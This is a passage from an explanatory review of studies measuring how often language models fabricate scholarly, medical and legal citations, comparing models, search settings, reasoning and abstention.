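| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.3% | 79.7% |

Working search would presumably affect whether the papers a model cites exist. However, Xu and colleagues controlled the setting through a third-party service and caution that it may not reflect the developers' own search and reasoning features. The second column is therefore poor evidence about whether search or reasoning helps.

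GPT-5's 42.5% rate with search off contrasts with Naser's audit, where GPT-5-mini ranked best of ten models. DeepSeek V3.1 was in both tests. Its rate was about two and a half times GPT-5-mini's in the audit, at the stricter cut-off, but about a third of GPT-5's here. GPT-5 is larger than GPT-5-mini and should be able to recall more papers, so a plausible explanation for the reversal is that the GPT-5 models do well when they can give few references and badly when they have to fill a list. This is uncertain because the tests also differ in fields and list length.

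The benchmark also cannot show whether GPT-5 is better than its predecessors, because it includes no earlier OpenAI model. GPT-4's lower rate of 18% in 2023 is not directly comparable, because GPT-4 chose about ten works, including books, for an essay on a broad topic, while GPT-5 had to name up to 30 works in a specialised field.

The rate also varied widely by field. Averaged over the models, it was 28.8% in computational linguistics and 80.2% in digital libraries, where GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both exceeded 90%. DeepSeek ranged from 2.6% in computer vision to 52.5% in a catch-all category. Part of this variation may come from the prompts. In the AI category, all of Grok 4 Fast's references were invalid, and most recombined the example papers in the prompt. The rate for one model in one field may therefore reflect an odd prompt more than the model's knowledge.

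The date of a reference also strongly influenced whether it was valid. Of the references that the models dated to 2000, 27.6% were invalid, compared with 98.75% of those dated to 2025. Models released during 2025 can't have been trained on many papers from that year.

### Stricter requests

Researchers often need recent papers, which are the ones models recall least. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (Zhao, Tang and Qian, 2026) tested four older models with search off, asking for a paragraph with five references on each of 144 questions from six areas of scholarship. With a plain prompt, 23.5% of GPT-4o's references matched a real work. When the prompt also required references from a set range of years, usually about five years ending in 2025, the share fell to 1.9%. For Claude Sonnet it fell from 38.1% to 11.9%.

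Almost all of the references had a year within the requested range. The models could meet that requirement by writing a suitable number, whether or not they knew of a paper from that year. A program that checked only format and dates would have passed these lists.

The shares of real references are low partly because Zhao and colleagues used a strict match and labelled doubtful cases "unresolved", including 48.4% of GPT-4o's references in the plain version. They checked a sample of 35 unresolved references by hand and found that 16 were fabricated, 4 were real and 15 remained unclear. If the same share of GPT-4o's unresolved references were fabricated, its fabrication rate would be about 50%, including the 28.1% that the program had already labelled fabricated.

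More demanding prompts did not lower every model's share of real references. When the researchers asked for a literature survey with eight references, the share rose from 38.1% to 47.5% for Claude Sonnet but fell from 9.0% to 2.0% for Qwen 2.5-14B, a much smaller model. A model that has memorized many papers can presumably cite more of them in a broad survey.

Newer systems may behave similarly. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic-style documents under different citation requirements. Documents written under stricter requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references, while those written with no requirements more often contained unsupported claims. These products can search the web on their own, and it is unclear whether search was on,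 so the result cannot be attributed to memory alone. With an average of nine documents per system, the test is also too small to show whether ChatGPT 5.1 did better than ChatGPT 4o.

### Reasoning models and the models of 2026

Naser left out o3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus on the grounds that reasoning models and very large models might fabricate and refuse differently. Xu and colleagues included two reasoning models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both did worse than DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which can answer with or without a long chain of thought. But the four models come from different developers and were trained on different data, so reasoning may not be the cause.

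Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, collecting 108,000 references on computer science topics from nine downloadable models with search off. Three were distilled models, which DeepSeek made by further training existing models to imitate the chains of thought of its reasoning model R1. When the prompt asked for 15 references, the ordinary assistant version of Qwen2.5-32B got every field right in 8.0% of them, and the distilled version in 3.0%. For the 14B models, the figures were 2.9% and 0.4%. The distilled 14B model also got fewer titles right, 10.9% against 29.1%, so its errors went beyond minor details.

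This suggests that training a model to reason does not by itself improve its memory for papers and can make it worse. The result may not carry over to o3 or GPT-5, because the distilled models are much smaller and learned by imitation, without reinforcement learning of their own. Chen and colleagues also found that every model had the most trouble with author names. When asked for 15 references per prompt, even the best model got the authors right in fewer than one reference in seven.

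Reasoning could still help a model judge which papers it knows. In a test in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), GPT-5 could search for each entry but chose not to for 49 of them. All but one were for popular papers, and its accuracy on them was 85.1%. A model with such judgement could give the references it remembers well and abstain from the rest, if the prompt allows it.

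Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no test of o3, GPT-5.6, GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 on general scholarly references, though one may exist elsewhere. This section therefore has no independent check on the fall in error rates that OpenAI has reported since GPT-5.5. The most recent models tested with search off were five released in 2026, which fabricated references in 35.3% of their responses in the biomedical study by Topaz and colleagues.

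The nearest evidence on Claude Fable 5 concerns web addresses. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do financial research online, tracked where the agents got the addresses of the pages they tried to open. In 26.7% of Fable 5's attempts, the website had not come up in any earlier search, so the model had presumably recalled it from memory. Across the models, such addresses failed significantly more often than those found by searching. Some did not exist, but others belonged to sites that block automated visitors, so the failure rate is not a fabrication rate. The results suggest that a leading 2026 model still sometimes relies on memory for an address it could look up.

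### Requested references and ordinary writing

All of these tests measure how a model responds when asked for references, usually a fixed number on a topic the researchers chose. This is the right design for comparing models because each gets the same request. Xu and colleagues describe their rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of how often fabrication happens in practice. People writing papers usually need a source for a particular claim, and they may search for it, ask a model, or copy it from another paper.

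According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), Algaba's team ran an experiment in 2024 with 166 machine-learning papers. They hid what the in-text citations referred to and asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 to suggest the missing references from memory. Only 64% to 68% of the suggestions were real papers. The median citation count of these real papers was 1,326 higher than that of the references originally cited.

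About a third of these suggestions did not exist, compared with 18% of GPT-4's references in the 2023 essays. The topics and the checking differ, but a gap is also plausible because a model writing its own essay can make claims for which it remembers a source, whereas a researcher's sentence is already written and may need one specific, little-known paper. Tests that ask for the main works on a topic could therefore understate how often a model fabricates references for an author with a half-finished draft.

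People may also discard a reference they don't recognise or look it up before using it, which reduces the number of invalid references they use. None of these tests measures how often they do this. The difference between test results and published work can be large. In the *GhostCite* benchmark, about half of the models' references were invalid, while Xu and colleagues' audit of published papers found an invalid reference in only about 1% of the papers.

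## Tests that ask models for medical references

Each test of general scholarly references covers only a year or two of models. In medicine, Topaz and colleagues gave the same test, with search off, to 26 models from eight developers, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) to Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026). Each model had to supply one reference for an existing passage, which is closer to what an author with a half-finished draft needs than a list of papers on a topic.

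### One missing reference

The researchers took 69 passages from published papers in ten biomedical fields, removed one reference from each and left a placeholder. In 19 passages the missing reference was real. In the other 50 it was a fabrication that the team had found in its audit of published papers. Each model received the passage and had to supply the title, authors, journal, year and a PubMed number or DOI. The researchers repeated this several times with two versions of the prompt and collected 24,518 usable answers, which they sorted as follows:

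1. If the model refused to give a reference, the answer counted as declined.
2. Otherwise a program searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and measured how similar the two titles were, character by character. A paper became a candidate at a similarity of 0.90, so a title of 100 characters could differ in about ten of them. A person then checked every candidate to rule out a different paper with a similar title.
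3. If no paper passed, the reference counted as fabricated.
4. If a paper passed, the researchers looked at the PubMed number and the DOI. They called the reference verifiable if at least one of these led to the paper, and a partial match if neither did.

The researchers then compared the journal, year and authors of each verifiable reference with the real record. They counted an author list as correct only if each surname and first initial matched the real name in the same position. A list shortened with "et al." could still be correct, but a list with invented co-authors could not, even if the first author was right.

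Under these rules, only the title determines whether a reference counts as fabricated. A reference with a real title and invented authors therefore doesn't count, but a reference to a real paper can count if the model garbles the title. One wrong seven-letter word in a 60-character title can be enough. Gaps in the indexes are probably a smaller problem, since the search also found 548 real works from outside biomedicine.

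### Older and newer models

Across all 26 models, 55.4% of the answers were fabricated, 30.9% were verifiable, 12.0% were partial matches and 1.7% were refusals. The fabrication rate varied widely by model. It was 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small Mistral model that produced no verifiable references, and below 15% for three of the strongest models.

The five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their answers. The rate was 58% for the four models from 2023 and 2024 and 59% for the seventeen from 2025, based on the paper's figures for each model. Mistral Small fabricated 71.4% of its answers and accounts for about half of the 2026 fabrications. The other four 2026 models together fabricated about 24%.

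The larger models are easier to compare one by one. All columns except the last give shares of all answers.

| Model | Released | Fabricated | Verifiable | Declined | Author list right, if verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 61.2% | 24.2% | 0.1% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 35.9% | 47.1% | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 38.1% | 44.1% | 0.1% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 36.4% | 52.3% | 0.5% | 59.7% |
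| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 14.5% | 75.8% | 0.2% | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 13.0% | 76.6% | 2.6% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 18.5% | 77.6% | 0.3% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 10.2% | 34.8% | 52.1% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 33.6% | 51.1% | 0.1% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 43.9% | 45.4% | 0.0% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 50.6% | 34.6% | 0.0% | 55.6% |
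| Grok 4.3 | April 2026 | 40.2% | 49.0% | 0.2% | 63.5% |

The fabrication rate of OpenAI's models dropped between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, stayed between 36% and 38% for a year and a half, and then fell to 14.5% with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2 came out four months after OpenAI's favourable results for gpt-5-thinking, yet it fabricated references about as often as GPT-4o. This does not contradict those results, because OpenAI compared gpt-5-thinking mainly with o3, and neither is among the 26 models. But it suggests that the gains of 2025 mostly did not extend to references recalled from memory. GPT-5.2 did improve on the details, getting the author list right twice as often as GPT-4o.

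The fabrication rate fell by 60% from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5. The drop looks real, although Topaz and colleagues collected only 414 answers from GPT-5.5, against 1,173 from GPT-5.2, and call all their comparisons between models descriptive. It is also larger than OpenAI's own tests would suggest, since GPT-5.5 made only a modest gain over GPT-5.4 in them. Some of the drop may have come with GPT-5.4, which Topaz and colleagues did not test.

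Even at the lower rate, an author who took 30 references from GPT-5.5 this way would get about four that don't exist. With GPT-4o, the author would get about eleven.

### Real papers with invented co-authors

A verifiable reference may still contain errors. Among these references, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. In most of the incorrect author lists, the first author was right and the model had made up the others. This fits Niimi's finding that models learn a paper's title and first author long before its co-authors.

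Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 found real papers equally often, but Opus 4.6 got the authors right in 78.7% of its verifiable references and Sonnet 4.5 in only 28.7%. As a result, 54.6% of all answers from Opus 4.6 were correct in every field the researchers checked, compared with 19.9% for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6 had the best result of the 26 models, followed by GPT-5.5 with 48.1%. The difference between those two could be chance, because there were few passages and the 95% intervals overlap (41.8% to 66.9% for Opus 4.6 and 39.4% to 57.2% for GPT-5.5). For the five 2026 models together, 31.8% of answers were correct in every field.

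These errors do much less harm than fabricated references, but they matter to the people whose names are missing and to an editor who must decide whether a reference with three unknown co-authors contains a mistake or is fabricated.

Models also rarely repeated published fabrications when tested on the 50 passages that had contained a fabricated reference in print. The titles they supplied had an average similarity of only 0.34 to the published fabrications, and the identifiers matched in 0.1% of cases. The models were evidently inventing new references rather than copying old ones from their training data. However, these passages may be unusually hard, because some may contain claims for which no good source exists. The published rates combine these passages with the others, so the rate for an ordinary sentence in a medical paper could be lower.

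### Reasoning models

Topaz and colleagues included several reasoning models but did not analyse them as a group. Among those identifiable by name, DeepSeek-R1 fabricated 33.6% of its answers, the lowest rate of any model with downloadable weights. OpenAI's two downloadable reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, fabricated 78.6% and 89.2%. Both did worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model that does not reason before answering.

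The closest to a controlled comparison is between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which come from the same developer. R1 is older, but its fabrication rate was about ten percentage points lower, and it got the author list right about twice as often. Reasoning might explain this, but V3.1 can run with or without reasoning, and the paper does not state which mode the researchers used.

A much smaller test included OpenAI's o1, the predecessor of o3. In February 2025, Eminovic, Levita and colleagues had o1 and DeepSeek-R1 write five essays and five short answers on neuroradiology, using the developers' public websites. *Open-source versus proprietary large language models for academic writing in medicine* (2026) reports that 36.7% of R1's references were fabricated but only 2.6% of o1's. These figures are misleading because the paper counted a reference as fabricated only if its DOI led to a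 different publication. References to works that could not be found anywhere were classed as unverifiable, and 64.1% of o1's were in that category. Together, the two categories show that 26 of o1's 39 references matched no real work, compared with 22 of R1's 49. Only about a fifth of each model's references were fully correct. The difference between the models is uncertain with so few references, and the description of the set-up does not mention search, but o1's error rate was clearly high.

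### What Claude Opus 4.8 gained by declining

Claude Opus 4.8 had a low fabrication rate of 10.2% because it declined about half of the requests. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were fabricated, compared with 18.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never declined.

Abstention helps most if the model declines where it would otherwise have fabricated a reference. For every 100 requests, Opus 4.6 gave about 78 verifiable references and 18 or 19 fabricated ones, and Opus 4.8 gave about 35 and 10. The newer model therefore gave eight or nine fewer fabricated references, but also 43 fewer verifiable ones. If Opus 4.6 had kept a random 48% of its answers, it would have given about 37 verifiable references and 9 fabricated ones, which is almost the same result. This suggests that Opus 4.8 was not good at telling which references it could trust. Opus 4.8 may remember fewer papers than Opus 4.6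 and have abstained sensibly given what it knew, but the test can't show what it would have written if it hadn't abstained.

Opus 4.8 is still safer for people who don't check references, because each request is about half as likely to produce a fake as with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 would be more useful to someone who checks every reference. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only other model to decline often, in 14.9% of its answers, and it fabricated 38.4% of the references it did give. The other 24 models each declined fewer than 3% of requests.

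### Well-known and little-known disorders

GPT-4o did better in a test where it could choose its own sources. In June 2025, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues asked it for six literature reviews with at least 20 references each (*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, 2025). They requested a general overview and a specialised review of digital treatments for each of three mental disorders. They chose disorders that differ in how much researchers have written about them. Depression has over 100 clinical trials of digital treatments, binge eating disorder about a dozen and body dysmorphic disorder even fewer.

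Of the 176 references, 35 (19.9%) were fabricated, nearly six per review. This is close to the 18% that Walters and Wilder found for GPT-4 two years earlier, although the topics were narrower. The rate varied greatly by disorder.

| Disorder | General overview | Digital treatments | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 | 3 of 33 | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 | 11 of 24 | 28% |
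| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 | 4 of 17 | 29% |

The specialised request sharply raised the fabrication rate for binge eating disorder but not for body dysmorphic disorder, where the general overview had the higher rate. Each combination of disorder and request type was tested with only one review, so chance could explain that reversal. The gap between depression and the other two disorders is much better supported. Averages across disorders can therefore mislead a doctor or student, because a model that is nearly reliable on depression can be unreliable on a disorder whose literature the reader also knows less well.

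GPT-4o fabricated 19.9% of its references in the test by Linardon and colleagues, compared with 35.9% in the test by Topaz and colleagues. Part of the difference must come from the task and part from the matching rule, since Linardon and colleagues accepted any real publication that closely matched the title and authors. Search may also have contributed, as they do not state whether it was on. Of the 33 DOIs that GPT-4o attached to fabricated references, 21 worked but led to unrelated papers, so checking only that the links worked would have missed those fabrications.

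### Tests of ChatGPT and other chat products

Most doctors use a chat product rather than a programming interface, so several teams have tested the products directly. The results depend on whether the product looked anything up, which few teams recorded.

In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, five medical students turned 70 recommendations from four orthopaedic guidelines into questions, and each put all of them to a paid ChatGPT account in early 2026. The 350 answers contained 2,736 references, of which 195 (7.1%) were fabricated. Most answers contained no fabricated references, but one contained seven. Only 49.3% of the references were correct in every field, and only 28 answers had a fully correct list. ChatGPT could search automatically, and the students neither controlled nor recorded when it did. They checked the references only against PubMed, so some of the 195 could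 be real works that PubMed does not cover.

The orthopaedic result of 7.1% cannot be compared with the 36.4% for GPT-5.2 or the 14.5% for GPT-5.5 in the test by Topaz and colleagues. Those two models answered from memory, whereas the orthopaedic result reflects an unknown mix of memory and search. The result also depends on how strictly titles are matched. The students found a wrong title in 30.7% of the references, often because ChatGPT had shortened it or merged two similar ones, and a strict title rule would have counted some of these references as fabricated.

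A model's fabrication rate can depend heavily on the test. The orthopaedic paper cites an earlier study by McCavitt and colleagues in which GPT-4o mini, a small model, fabricated 7.9% of 2,556 references on hip fractures. The same model fabricated 83.4% in the 26-model test. This tenfold gap is larger than almost any difference between models within a single test. So the similar rates of 7.9% and 7.1% are no evidence that ChatGPT failed to improve, and a drop would have been weak evidence of improvement.

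Kutluay and Kondil (2026), in *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, switched search on, but the output did not show whether ChatGPT used it. In March 2026 they asked for a plan for treating open fractures and then for three PubMed-indexed references on each of its 15 steps. Of the 45 references, 15 could not be verified, 19 contained errors and 11 were fully correct. The count of 15 may overstate fabrication because it included books and guidelines. The count of 11 overstates ChatGPT's accuracy because eight of these were the same review article, cited under eight different steps. Every real paper was relevant to its step, so ChatGPT seems to have identified the kind of source needed without being able to reproduce the citation reliably.

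*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026) comes closest to the conditions of the 26-model test. In March 2026, Seifi and Seyfi used the paid websites of three developers with search switched off, and asked for ten references from 2020 or later on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of brain injuries. GPT-5.3 fabricated 27 of 100 references, a rate between those of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 in the 26-model test. Kutluay and Kondil could not verify a similar share, 15 of 45, in the same month with search available. The rates may be close because ChatGPT did not search in Kutluay and Kondil's session, though their sample is small enough that the true rate could be anywhere from 21% to 48%.

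DeepSeek-V3 fabricated only 8 of 100 references in this test, while its successor V3.1 fabricated 43.9% in the 26-model test. DeepSeek's models may be much better at choosing papers for a list than at finding one for a given sentence, since V3.1 also had the lowest fabrication rate in the computer science benchmark by Xu and colleagues. Grok-4 fabricated half of its references overall, but none of the ten on raised pressure in the skull and nine of the ten on complications after a brain haemorrhage. Each list came from one conversation, so its references tended to be real or fabricated together, and the 100 references are much weaker evidence than 100 separate requests would be.

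Adıgüzel and Çeler (2026), in *Accuracy and Error Patterns of References Generated by Large Language Models*, found almost no fabricated references. In April 2026 they asked ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for references on root canal treatment, and only one of the 150 references from each model matched no real work. However, only 25.3% of ChatGPT's references were fully correct, compared with 79.3% of Claude's, because ChatGPT got the title wrong in 46.7% of its references and the DOI in 62.7%. Adıgüzel and Çeler do not say whether either product could search, and search might explain why so few references were fabricated.

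| Test | Product | Search | References | Fabricated or not found | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o | Not stated | 176 | 19.9% | 43.8% |
| *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* | ChatGPT-5 | Available, use not recorded | 2,736 | 7.1% | 49.3% |
| Kutluay and Kondil | ChatGPT-5.3 | Switched on, use unknown | 45 | 33.3% | 24.4% |
| Seifi and Seyfi | GPT-5.3 | Off | 100 | 27% | 31% |
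| Seifi and Seyfi | DeepSeek-V3 | Off | 100 | 8% | 77% |
| Seifi and Seyfi | Grok-4 | Off | 100 | 50% | 27% |
| Adıgüzel and Çeler | ChatGPT-5 | Not stated | 150 | 0.7% | 25.3% |
| Adıgüzel and Çeler | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not stated | 150 | 0.7% | 79.3% |

The fabrication rates in the table for products called GPT-5 or GPT-5.3 run from below 1% to 33%, and the differences in search, topic and matching rule are enough to account for that range. The rate can also depend on how the same questions are given to the same model. Dhaimade and Henderson (2026), in *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, had GPT-5 answer 331 exam questions on gum disease and cite a source for each. When they pasted in the whole exam at once, 51.5% of its citations were fabricated, inaccessible or unrelated to the question, compared with 32.0% when they asked one question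 at a time. Claude Sonnet 4's share was 5.6%, also with one question at a time.

*Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots* (Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues, 2026, in Medical Science Monitor) compared three versions of ChatGPT and three of Gemini, and did separate the two chatbots that had search on from the four that didn't. On three consecutive days, the researchers asked each chatbot for papers on 25 ear, nose and throat guidelines, all with at least 100 citations, and they checked 1,947 references. The two with search did best, but only 51% of the references from the better one, ChatGPT-4.1, were accurate. Between 0% and 26% of references were totally false, depending on the version and day. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated 38.1% and 50.6% in the 26-model test, so widely cited guidelines were again the easier case. The answers also changed from day to day. The chatbots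 correctly gave the expected guideline on all three days for only 4% to 20% of the topics, depending on the chatbot.

Some high error rates reported in this field do not measure fabrication. *Errors in AI-Assisted Retrieval of Medical Literature* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that five free chatbots failed completely on 47.8% of 2,000 references. A reference counted as a complete failure if its DOI, PubMed number and Google Scholar link were all wrong and the article used as the prompt did not cite it. A real and relevant paper with wrong identifiers could therefore count as a complete failure.

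### Training date, size and prompts

The 26-model test is the best evidence that the strongest 2026 models invent fewer medical references from memory, but it does not show why. Newer models usually have later training data, and Topaz and colleagues point out that this may explain some of the improvement. The training data of newer models may even include the papers that the test passages come from, along with their reference lists.

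The effects of model size and release date are also hard to separate. Among tested models of different sizes from the same developer, the smallest produced the lowest share of verifiable references. The rate was 13.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 2.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 36.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. Across Alibaba's three Qwen3 models, it rose from 0.9% at 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) to 12.9% at 235 billion. GPT-5.5 may therefore do better than GPT-5.2 because it is larger, because its training data includes more recent papers, or because OpenAI trained it differently. A hospital that runs a small model from 2025 or 2026 on its own computers should not expect it to match the leading models' rates.

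The prompts may also raise the rates. Topaz and colleagues required the 26 models to give a complete record with an identifier, and they say that rates in ordinary use may differ. Kutluay and Kondil suspect that requiring three references per step led ChatGPT to repeat the same review or invent a reference when it had no more real papers to give. Smaller changes in wording seem to matter less. Adıgüzel and Çeler tried a plain request, one that required PubMed-indexed papers, and one that told the model to act as an expert librarian and give only real references. They found no significant difference in overall accuracy, but with 100 references per wording they could have missed a small one.

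Requiring every field may also remove a useful warning sign, because a model that must always supply an identifier will supply one for invented papers too. When Seifi and Seyfi let the models leave out identifiers, 54% of the fabricated references had neither a DOI nor a PubMed number, compared with 26% of the others. The difference came from GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 and is too weak to rely on, since nearly half of the fabricated references had an identifier.

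## Tests that ask models for case citations

No legal test covers as many models as the medical test by Topaz and colleagues, and the longest series of comparable legal results ends with GPT-5.1, from November 2025. But every US case has a structured record, so legal researchers can check what a model writes about it field by field.

### Questions about real cases

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, used those records to write questions with known answers, ranging from who wrote an opinion to whether two cases conflict. They ran over 200,000 queries on each of GPT-3.5, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's PaLM 2, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The general-purpose models gave false answers at least 58% of the time.

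The reported error rate is a minimum because the test missed any error a model repeated. When the researchers asked what a case had decided, they had each model answer twice and looked for contradictions between the two answers. Liu and colleagues later checked 300 of these answers in Westlaw. The original method had passed 115 of them, but only 42 were right.

These results describe models from 2023, and a false answer about a real case is not a fabricated citation. However, the models often failed to correct a false legal assumption in the question, which is relevant to court papers because someone who asks for a brief is asking for support whether or not the law provides any. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) describes the same weakness in AI tools for legal research. Users who ask for help with a mistaken legal argument often get plausible text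 built on invented or misdescribed cases.

### Eight ChatGPT models drafting court documents

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson collected court filings that contained AI-generated fabrications, worked out prompts that could have produced them, and gave the same 92 prompts to eight OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. One prompt describes the finances of a plaintiff who objects to a recommendation that would make her pay court fees, and includes an instruction to cite relevant cases. The models wrote over 8,000 case citations, about 11 per document, and the researchers looked them up in CourtListener and Westlaw.

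The GPT-3.5 models fabricated about 25% of their citations. The early GPT-4o releases of mid-2024 had the lowest rate, at 1.23%. GPT-5.1, the newest model, fabricated 6.57%, significantly more than the August 2024 release of GPT-4o (p = 0.001). Liu and colleagues calculated the p-value by bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the data to estimate how much a result varies by chance.

The choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the rise. The prompts came from filings in which some model had already failed, and if GPT-4o wrote some of those filings, this selection would bias the test against GPT-4o, not GPT-5.1. The result still calls for caution because the prompts may cover fewer situations than their number suggests. The two that the paper prints are about the same plaintiff and the same kind of objection.

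GPT-4o's rate here is far below its 35.9% in the test by Topaz and colleagues, presumably because the legal prompts let a model choose which cases to cite, and an objection about court fees can rely on standard decisions.

### More citations, to less famous cases

The work of checking these documents depends on more than the fabrication rate. Newer models cite more cases per document and often choose less famous ones, which take longer to verify. Other courts had cited the typical case in a GPT-3.5 document over 500 times, compared with 105 times for the typical case from the GPT-4o release that chose the least-known cases.

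GPT-4o cited the least-known cases and had the lowest fabrication rate. Avoiding obscure cases cannot explain why it fabricated less than GPT-3.5, so it probably did remember more cases. In Naser's audit of scholarly references, by contrast, GPT-5-mini made fewer mistakes than GPT-4o-mini but also cited fewer and more famous papers.

A GPT-3.5 document with 4 citations and a GPT-5.1 document with 15 would each contain about one fabrication on average, but the person checking the second document would have to look up 15 cases instead of 4 to find it. If GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 both wrote 11 citations per document, and fabrications occurred independently, about 13% of GPT-4o's documents would contain at least one fabrication, compared with 53% of GPT-5.1's.

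### Whether GPT-5.1 searched or reasoned

Liu and colleagues do not state whether search was on or whether the models reasoned before answering. Search was probably off, because they list dated model versions from OpenAI's API, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 and gpt-5.1-2025-11-13.

It is less clear whether the model reasoned before answering. Through the interface, GPT-5 reasons by default, while GPT-5.1 reasons only if the developer turns it on. If the researchers kept the default settings, the 6.57% comes from a model that answered without a chain of thought, so it is weak evidence about reasoning models.

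The researchers chose the eight models because each had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, which people without a lawyer are likely to use. In their blog post, Liu and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to free or low-cost models and suggest that developers send legal questions to stronger models.

### o3 on the Japanese bar exam

In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) gave 21 essay questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams to o3, a reasoning model, and to GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Each model answered with the question alone, with sample answers to other questions added, and with both sample answers and the text of the relevant statutes. Law faculty graded the essays out of 100.

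A law school graduate then checked every statute and precedent that the essays mentioned. A mention counted as false if its name or number matched no real source, or if it misquoted a real one. The measure is broader than fabrication because it includes misquotations of real statutes.

| Model | Prompt | Mentions | False | False, share | False per essay | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
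| o3 | Question only | 681 | 236 | 34.7% | 11.2 | 29.8 |
| o3 | With sample answers | 574 | 177 | 30.8% | 8.4 | 29.4 |
| o3 | With samples and statutes | 552 | 126 | 22.8% | 6.0 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o | Question only | 103 | 12 | 11.7% | 0.6 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o | With sample answers | 139 | 16 | 11.5% | 0.8 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | With samples and statutes | 166 | 17 | 10.2% | 0.8 | 17.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Question only | 144 | 21 | 14.6% | 1.0 | 22.3 |
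| Claude 3 Opus | With sample answers | 301 | 53 | 17.6% | 2.5 | 30.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | With samples and statutes | 356 | 18 | 5.1% | 0.9 | 37.1 |

When the models were given only the question, o3's share of false mentions was three times GPT-4o's, and because o3 mentioned far more sources, it made nearly twenty times as many false mentions. It also made almost five times as many correct ones (445 compared with 91) and got a much better grade. OpenAI reported the same pattern for o3 on questions about people, where it made more true claims and more false claims than o1. A student or lawyer who chose o3 for its better essays would have had to check about 32 mentions per essay and remove 11.

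Across all the essays, 66.9% of the 441 mentions of precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of the 2,575 mentions of statutes. Citing precedents more often than the other models could explain part of o3's higher error rate, but not all of it. Even if o3 had made all 441 mentions of precedents, about 18% of its statute mentions would still have been false, compared with 11% for the other two models together.

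Adding the statutes to the prompt lowered the share of false mentions from 30.8% to 22.8% for o3 and from 17.6% to 5.1% for Claude 3 Opus. Some of that improvement comes from copying, since repeating a statute from the prompt counts as a correct mention. o3 still made six false mentions per essay, which suggests that it kept citing sources beyond those in the prompt. The results come from Japanese law and a model that OpenAI has since replaced, so they are weak evidence of how a 2026 reasoning model would cite US cases.

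### Reasoning switched on and off

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison for US law. It tested several models both with and without reasoning on legal questions, many of them from bar exams. The model had to support its claims with citations, and another model then asked two follow-up questions. The researchers sampled up to five claims from each answer. A grading model with web access counted a claim as a hallucination if it could not find the cited source or if the source did not support the claim.

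With search off, the shares of hallucinated claims in the legal questions were:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.8% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4% | 33.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.4% | 55.7% |

Reasoning helped OpenAI's models but made almost no difference to DeepSeek's. More reasoning did not reliably lower the hallucination rate. GPT-5.2 hallucinated 28.8% of its claims at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, while Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three. Both models cited more distinct sources when they reasoned more. GPT-5.2 cited 647 without reasoning and 920 at the highest setting, so its lower rate of false claims came with more sources to check.

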